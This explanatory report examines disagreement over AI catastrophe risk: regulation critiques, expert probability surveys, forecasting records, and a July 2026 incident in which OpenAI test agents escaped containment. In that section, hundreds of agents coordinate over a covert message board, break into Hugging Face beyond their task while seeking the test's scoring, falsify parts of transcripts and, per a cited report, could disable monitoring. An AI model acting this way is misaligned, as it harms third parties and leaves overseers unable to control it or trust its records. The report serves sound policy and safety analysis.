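In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2022), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, criticizes risk regulation, in which governments accept a technology and require its makers to measure and reduce its dangers. She sees why lawmakers like this approach for AI. AI's harms affect many people at once, their causes are hard to prove in court, and some have not happened yet, so ordinary lawsuits work poorly. But risk regulation brings what she calls "policy baggage", problems already familiar from other fields.

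One problem with risk assessment is that it favors harms people can count. In a hypothetical example, a police force wants to use face recognition on crowds. An assessment finds that the system wrongly flags 5% of Black people and 1% of white people. The supplier reduces the rate for Black people to 1%, and the system passes. Some people now stay away from protests because they fear the cameras, but the assessment doesn't measure that. People in the crowd may also have had no chance to comment on the system.

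The assessment also did not cover whether the police should scan crowds at all. Kaminski summarizes this objection in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, using the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for the habit of trying to improve a technology without asking whether anyone should use it. She also thinks governments have chosen a weak form of risk regulation that relies on companies' self-assessments, and have neglected stronger tools such as conditional licensing, liability and design mandates.

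Kaminski wrote before states passed laws on frontier AI, but much of her criticism applies to those laws. SB 53, for example, leaves developers to decide whether to train a more dangerous model. People who want to pause AI development make a similar complaint, though for a different reason.

Risk regulation can be stricter. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses by risk and bans some, including certain kinds of social scoring. Kaminski's stronger tools also have difficulties. Licensing frontier models, for example, would require the kind of knowledge that Hadfield says governments lack.

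The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* criticizes broad AI laws. It accepts that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, but argues that laws should target the point where each risk arises. A law against biological weapons, for example, might tighten security at companies that make DNA to order and leave most AI developers alone. This approach works for dangers with a known bottleneck, but it would be harder to apply to an AI that escaped control in an unforeseen way.

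### Harm from the fear itself

Jensen Huang became the most prominent business critic of the warnings in September 2026, when he was chief executive of Nvidia, the chipmaker he co-founded. Nvidia announced his resignation in November. Huang put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at "0%" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). He called AI leaders irresponsible for frightening the public and suspected them of "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He also said that predictions of doom "are hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

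Huang's 0% covers only about four years, so someone could agree with him and still accept Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over a decade, if most of the danger comes after 2030. Nvidia was also treating the smaller dangers as real. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that the company was working to prevent further breaches by AI agents.

There is some evidence of distress. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that staff at leading AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could do serious harm. Jordan thinks the dominance of talk about catastrophe harms young people and the development of technology. But whether the warnings do more harm than good depends on whether they are true, since a true warning can save lives even if it frightens people.

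The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei shares that concern but still wants to slow down.

### More regulation or less

These critics want very different things from the law:

| Critic | What they want |
|---|---|
| Calo | Strong rules on AI's present harms |
| Kaminski | Stronger tools, such as licensing and liability, and attention to whether to use AI at all |
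| Kapoor and Narayanan | Liability for what AI agents do, and standards for how companies manage them |
| LeCun | Proper safety standards, with no slowdown |
| Huang | Existing laws in place of new AI regulation |

Jordan distrusts the companies' requests for regulation, which he calls "theater". He thinks they want to look responsible while keeping control over how governments regulate them.

Huang and Calo could both oppose a bill on extinction risk but might disagree about other AI bills. If a legislature considered licensing software that screens job applicants, Calo's argument would support strict rules, while Huang's would support relying on existing discrimination laws.

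## Why the probability estimates differ

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from less than 0.1% to more than 20%. Much of the gap exists because researchers asked different kinds of experts about different events and periods, and combined the answers in different ways. The rest is real disagreement about what very capable AI would do, and forecasters' past records do little to resolve it.

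### What the forecasting panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In an earlier round, the 277 experts were computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and think-tank researchers, according to FRI's *Wave 2* (2025).

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panelists gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives figures that assume neither scenario.

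| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | Not given |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The middle row shows roughly how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If the two futures were the only possibilities, a 25% chance of rapid progress would give 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2% by 2050, which matches the table. The 2030 figures imply almost the same chance, 24%. This check is rough because medians do not combine exactly and progress could fall between the two futures.

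Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments to act.

FRI also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Panelists most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The superforecasters thought this smaller disaster more likely than the experts did, so a general belief that AI is safe does not explain their low estimates of extinction.

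A median also doesn't show how widely experts' estimates vary. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, across all its questions, came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### What the MIT and Queensland study found

Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study began in September 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

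Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they split 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The average estimate for catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks.

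The experts also answered for a future with practical, cost-effective safeguards:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. They put environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Few people would picture either as a single disaster, so the experts were evidently judging a much broader set of outcomes than FRI's panel.

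### What AI researchers said in 2023

The largest of these surveys is older, dating from 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research organization, questioned 2,778 AI researchers and published the results in a journal in 2025. Half of the respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

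*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the mean answer was much higher, at 14.4% for the next 100 years. A few very high answers can cause a difference like this. For example, if ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 20 and 80%, their median would be 5% and their mean 14.4%. A journalist could accurately write that the typical researcher sees a 1-in-20 chance, or that researchers on average see a 1-in-7 chance.

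Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. If a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of such a machine, and a 5% chance that it would cause extinction if it is built, the overall risk from it is 1%, but a reader who overlooks the assumption would report 5%.

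Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully, since nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers are worried, and that at least one survey should ask.

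The wording of a question can greatly change the estimates people give. In research connected with FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. Experts deal with probabilities more often and may be less easily swayed, but they are also estimating the risk of something that has never happened.

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% answered. If half of all AI researchers were worried, and 20% of the worried ones answered but only 8% of the others, worried researchers would make up 71% of the sample. They could also be underrepresented, if they were less likely to answer than the others. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that senior people were too busy to reply. She also noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where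 researchers may be more concerned about present harms.

Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop frontier development. But that preference does not show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

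### Comparing the two newest surveys

It is tempting to add up the MIT results. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be:

1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup> ≈ 85%

The answer depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence:

| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
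| All independent | 85% |
| Three independent groups, with the risks in each group always occurring together | 27% |
| All 18 always occur together | 10% |

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe. They did not ask experts for that probability, and they think the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The study's figures still imply a minimum of 21.5%, the estimate for dangerous capabilities, because the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of the most likely one.

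The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel's estimates imply a lower probability for a similar period. If FRI's event happens by 2050, the median expert sees a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of the event happening by 2050 gives about 15%. The lower figure is surprising because FRI's definition is easier to meet. It requires 50 deaths, whereas the MIT definition requires more than a million, and both have the same $100 billion threshold for damage.

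The MIT study's 21.5% estimate assumes that nobody takes new measures against AI risks. FRI's panelists were predicting what will happen, so they could allow for new laws and better security. With practical safeguards, the largest single risk in the MIT study is 12%, which no longer conflicts with the forecasters' 15%. However, the two results are consistent only if the risks overlap heavily. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 80% even with safeguards.

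The risk categories overlap. If a company skips a safety test to release a model before a competitor, and a criminal then uses the model to shut down a power grid, that disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and governance failure.

Saeri and colleagues reported means, while FRI reported medians. The MIT experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, so a few high answers could have raised the mean for those outcomes. If their answers were as skewed as those in Grace's survey, a mean of 10% would correspond to a median of about 3.5%.

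The point system may also have raised the estimates. Psychologists have found that people who divide a probability among several categories tend to spread it too evenly. An expert with no idea what would happen might have given each of the five levels 20 points, and so put the chance of catastrophe at 20%.

**What counts as catastrophic.** MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the data, says experts had to use the most severe level if a risk could cause several types of harm. One example of catastrophic infrastructure damage was "multiple countries without power". The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was not caused by AI, and most people had electricity again by the next morning. A similar blackout caused by AI might count as catastrophic on the MIT scale but do too little damage to count as FRI's smaller event.

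FRI also asked about a single event, while the MIT experts could add up losses over five years. In 2025, Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime. FRI's median expert expects the reported losses to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even if AI progress is slow. At that rate, the total would pass $100 billion within five years without a single historic attack. AI would cause only part of the losses, but some experts may have had this kind of accumulation in mind.

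The experts in the MIT survey specialize in AI risk. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Another 109 joined through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that experts may worry most about their own subject. The smallest group, 34 people, rated environmental harm.

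The researchers did not vary these features one at a time, so the effect of each one is unknown. Together they could easily account for the difference between 15% and 21.5%. The two surveys are therefore weak evidence that forecasters and AI-risk specialists disagree about the next five years.

### Tools or agents?

Differences in method cannot fully explain why the estimates differ. In an earlier FRI project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discussed the same question at length. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

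For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind differing risk estimates. He found two clusters of opinion. Experts in one cluster see AI as a tool that humans can control. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Experts in the other cluster see advanced AI as an agent that could develop a drive to preserve itself and resist control.

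These beliefs support one another. Someone who thinks an AI will never have goals has no reason to expect it to resist being switched off, and is more likely to consider the warnings overstated than someone who does expect it to resist.

The two sides agree on more than their estimates suggest. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both. These respondents may think the risks deserve research but that the most extreme warnings exaggerate them.

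Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety research. One is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. Only 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

Respondents who knew less about safety research were less worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

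Learning about AI safety concepts may make some people more worried, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The worry may also come first, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

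Field tested whether reading could change respondents' opinions by giving each of them one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions moved only slightly, and the differences between the texts' effects were not statistically significant. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

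### Do the professions disagree?

Field's survey is one of the few that breaks its results down by occupation, though only within AI. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
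| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers gave higher estimates than academics and people in industry, whose answers were similar. But the groups are tiny, and the averages are consistent with only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the survey. People who thought the danger was exaggerated would also be less likely to choose a career in AI safety, so the gap does not show that the work itself makes people more worried.

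The larger surveys included more professions but pooled their answers. The MIT study's experts included 102 people from universities, 12 from governments and nine from frontier AI companies. Noam Kolt, who wrote *Algorithmic Black Swans*, was among the experts. Saeri and colleagues published the study's severity results by type of risk, with no separate figures for lawyers, officials or developers. FRI's published summary of its 2026 survey compares experts with superforecasters and the public, but doesn't compare computer scientists with economists.

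No one appears to have asked lawyers, security practitioners, developers and insurers the same survey question about catastrophe. The security practitioners were asked about a lower death toll than FRI's experts and were recruited through different networks, so the two sets of estimates are not directly comparable, though the practitioners' may look higher. There will be little evidence that one profession is more worried than another until researchers ask each group about the same event and date.

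### Who has forecast AI well?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Participants had four months to discuss their reasons and earned rewards for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

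Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
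| The observed score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These are not four independent mistakes. Anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that extended past trends. The superforecasters' caution made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on carbon capture, a climate technology on which the experts made larger errors. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual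 figure was 0.01 million.

Newer forecasts show a similar pattern. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders predicted would take six months typically took between six and 18.

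Todd also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open maths problem by the end of 2027, and the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect that until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

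Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. The median forecast of AI's FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 82% and the median forecast was 62%. Underestimating hacking skills matters more for catastrophic risk than underestimating mathematical skills, because better hacking could directly increase the damage from misuse or loss of control.

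### Why a good record on AI progress is not enough

The people who best predicted AI progress may not give the best estimates of catastrophe, because those estimates have at least two parts: how capable AI will become, and how likely it is to cause a disaster if it becomes that capable. Todd's comparison is mainly about the first part. Someone could have predicted every test score correctly and still be wrong about whether companies will secure their systems or governments will step in.

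Based on FRI's 2026 figures, an expert who became certain that AI progress would be rapid might raise their estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 5%. The same proportional increase would explain little of the gap between the skeptical and concerned groups in the 22-person project. It would raise the skeptics' estimate from 0.12% to 0.3%, compared with the concerned group's 20%. Most of the disagreement between the two groups must therefore be about what happens after AI becomes very capable.

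The superforecasters' mistakes give some reason to raise their estimates. Forecasters often start with how frequently similar things have happened. AI had never won a gold medal in mathematics before 2025, and it has never caused a global catastrophe. If the superforecasters relied too heavily on the past when forecasting the medal, they may be doing the same with catastrophe. However, most dramatic changes still arrive late or not at all, as the carbon-capture results illustrate.

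The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risks, and the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

Waiting to see what happens will resolve the disagreement only slowly. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.1% chance and another gives it 5%, the absence of a catastrophe would be consistent with both forecasts. Someone who began equally confident in the two forecasters should then be only about 51% confident in the first. Forecasts of smaller disasters will be a better test, because those disasters are more likely to happen and people would survive to record them.

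In September 2026, FRI began publishing forecasts of catastrophic risk made by a group of AI models. The best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary questions, and they can update their answers whenever there is news. But they learned about AI risk largely from what people have written, so their agreement with human experts would add little independent evidence. Neither the models nor superforecasters have a record of predicting global catastrophes, so their accuracy on ordinary questions may not extend to catastrophic risk.

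## How one security incident in July 2026 was read as evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. The break-in injured nobody and did little lasting damage. OpenAI treated it as a warning about future AI, California's attorney general called it foreseeable, and several critics blamed a careless test. They agreed on most of the facts, but each profession has its own rules about what conclusions the facts can support.

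### What happened

On July 8, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

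OpenAI (2026) first said the agents had been trying to get the test's solutions. METR studied about 1,300 agent transcripts and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They had already worked out the expected answers, but their written reasoning shows that they thought the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack would not have improved their scores.

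METR's evidence has limits. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR acknowledged that its effort not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its wording, but it stood by its conclusions.

### OpenAI's "warning shot"

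OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. For a developer, one success is enough to prove a capability. OpenAI had seen its models carry out long attacks in simulations before July, and the incident showed that they could do so against a real company.

OpenAI then measured how much its usual safeguards, which it had not applied to this test, would have helped. The models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. The company also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

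These results are reassuring about the safeguards, but a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at this scale. If 1 in 50 agents without safeguards would attack a system, 400 out of 20,000 would. With safeguards, four still would, and in July a single agent set up the main message board that the others used.

### What security practitioners wanted to know

Security analysts can act on a possible threat long before anyone proves it is real. The agents were able to attack Hugging Face but had no hostile purpose, and a criminal group or a foreign government could supply one. The security company Rapid7 warned in *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) that agents might now behave less like tools than like "an autonomous intrusion path". OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

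Defenders also learned that restrictions on AI can hinder them. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face used Chinese models to investigate the attack because the safeguards on the leading American models blocked the work.

According to Platformer, some safety experts thought the incident showed that OpenAI's model had crossed the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework, because the agents had found and used unknown flaws without help. A model crosses that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". But the agents attacked only a few organizations, and a platform for sharing AI models may not count as a hardened critical system. OpenAI has promised that if a model crosses the threshold, it will halt further development until it has specified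 adequate safeguards.

OpenAI did not answer Platformer's question about the threshold. In August, OpenAI wrote that its next models, called Astra, "may have cyber-critical capabilities". The company set the threshold itself, so another developer could reach a different conclusion about the same break-in under its own rules.

### Foreseeability and missing records

Lawyers have to prove what a particular company knew and did, so fifteen state attorneys general began by asking for evidence. In a letter of August 3 from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including those on any staff complaints about safeguards and any earlier intrusions. The letter also told OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show that it ran them responsibly. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24.

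Members of Congress can ask questions without proving fault, and on July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that the agents had escaped and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time.

Accounts partly conflict on when OpenAI noticed the attack. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI identified its own agents only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, went further in the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026) and said that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI says that one of its own security alerts led it to the agents on July 19. The company's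 internal logs could settle the matter, but Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for.

The evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack is fairly strong:

- Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it an "open secret" that AI developers had long expected such an incident.
- The authors of ExploitGym, some of them from OpenAI, had reported in May that agents strayed from their assigned targets. One OpenAI model captured 210 of the test's hidden codes, but 90 did not count because it had used a different flaw, according to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*
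- An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and getting unauthorized internet access in late May. The company admits that it should have responded earlier.

A plaintiff has to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable, but not that anyone predicted 700 agents would attack Hugging Face. However, warning signs look clearer after an accident, and a company that runs thousands of tests sees a lot of odd behavior that leads to nothing. Salib suspects that OpenAI's staff were not alarmed in May because agents try to get around restrictions all the time. If so, the company had more reason to expect trouble, even if no single episode stood out.

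It was also unclear whether the break-in had to be reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that state reporting laws arguably did not cover it, partly because it was hard to show that the break-in had materially increased catastrophic risk.

A criminal case would be harder to prove than a civil one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the agents' actions would probably have broken the main US computer-crime law if a person had carried them out. But the security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether the computer-crime law could apply to a company whose agent acted on its own.

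### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by promising strong safeguards while testing models it "knew to be dangerous" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. States have used nuisance law against polluters and opioid makers. In this case, the court will have to decide whether the danger of further attacks is enough to count as a public nuisance.

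According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money and profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The penalties would total $400,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $5 billion if the judge instead counted a million customers who had relied on misleading promises.

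OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office. Pointing to other labs could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes the danger look more foreseeable.

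Bonta generally has to show that his allegations are more likely true than not. He can do that without estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a victory would be little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Was it just a careless test?

Skeptics want to rule out ordinary causes before accepting an extraordinary one, and the July test had plenty of ordinary faults. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had also left its usual safeguards off.

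Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, wrote in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the models "escaped because someone left the door open" (Klonick, 2026). She thinks that the evidence shows an ordinary company cutting corners, and that OpenAI's account of the failure also served as an advertisement for its models. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Other security professionals were more impressed, including Sean Cassidy, head of security at the financial technology firm Plaid, who described it as "the most important day in information security".

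The test's faults explain why the agents started to cheat and how they got out, but not fully why hundreds of them went on to attack another company, even though some noted in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. Other agents refused to take part. Platformer argues that OpenAI can be responsible for what its models do without fully controlling them. Klonick's preferred remedies, such as independent audits of test environments, would be useful on either view.

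### Near misses in AI, aviation and nuclear power

The incident shows that hundreds of agents can work together outside the limits their developer set and harm a real company without human direction. It does not show how likely a catastrophe is. A forecaster would also need to know how often such incidents happen and how likely each one is to become a catastrophe. Ten incidents a year would create a risk of about 1% a year if each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, but only 0.001% a year if each had a 1-in-1,000,000 chance.

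A near miss can raise or lower the estimate of that chance. The agents gained high-level access to parts of two companies' systems, and OpenAI took eight days to notice, so agents with a more destructive goal might have done much more damage. But Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack with its existing defenses.

None of the 80 incidents in the California complaint was a catastrophe, but that does not settle the question either. If the incidents were independent and equally dangerous, the record would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of catastrophe was below about 4% per incident. It could still be 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Outsiders also do not know how many tests OpenAI ran, but Anthropic reported a total of 141,006 test runs for its own review, according to The Next Web.

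Airlines learned to share reports of near misses after a crash in 1974, when a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Two years later, the US government set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

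The nuclear industry had a similar failure. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. They realized what was wrong in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

US nuclear regulators now estimate how close serious incidents came to damaging a reactor core. They look at which safety systems were still working and how often each kind fails. They can do this because engineers know how a reactor's parts depend on one another. Nobody has a comparable model of AI agents, so OpenAI learned which faults to correct after the July incident but could not estimate how close the incident came to disaster.

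AI companies also lack the protection that pilots have. Bonta cited OpenAI's own publications in his complaint, including an October report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from case studies, including aviation and nuclear energy, that careful documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. OpenAI's experience partly supports both views, since Bonta also attacked the company for incidents it had not disclosed.

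### What would change their minds

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. The results could move each group, though for different reasons:

| Group | Would give more reason for concern | Would give less |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Agents escape with all the usual safeguards on | Outside testers repeatedly fail to defeat the safeguards |
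| Security practitioners | A hostile group uses agents against a well-defended target | Defenders regularly stop such attacks early |
| Lawyers | Records show that managers ignored specific warnings | Records show precautions that experts considered adequate at the time |
| Skeptics | Agents break out of a well-built test with solvable tasks | Investigators trace every incident to basic security errors |
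| Forecasters | Incidents per test run rise as models improve | Years of heavy use pass without a serious incident |

A company would need about 300,000 independent runs without an escape to be 95% confident that agents escape in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs. It would also need to know that its records were accurate. METR found that agents in the July incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

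## Where the assessments enter law and policy

Three US states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk. None of these laws requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The European Union, by contrast, can order a company to withdraw a model. Congress has passed no comparable law, so federal agencies have used older powers over exports and consumer protection.

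### The bill California's governor vetoed

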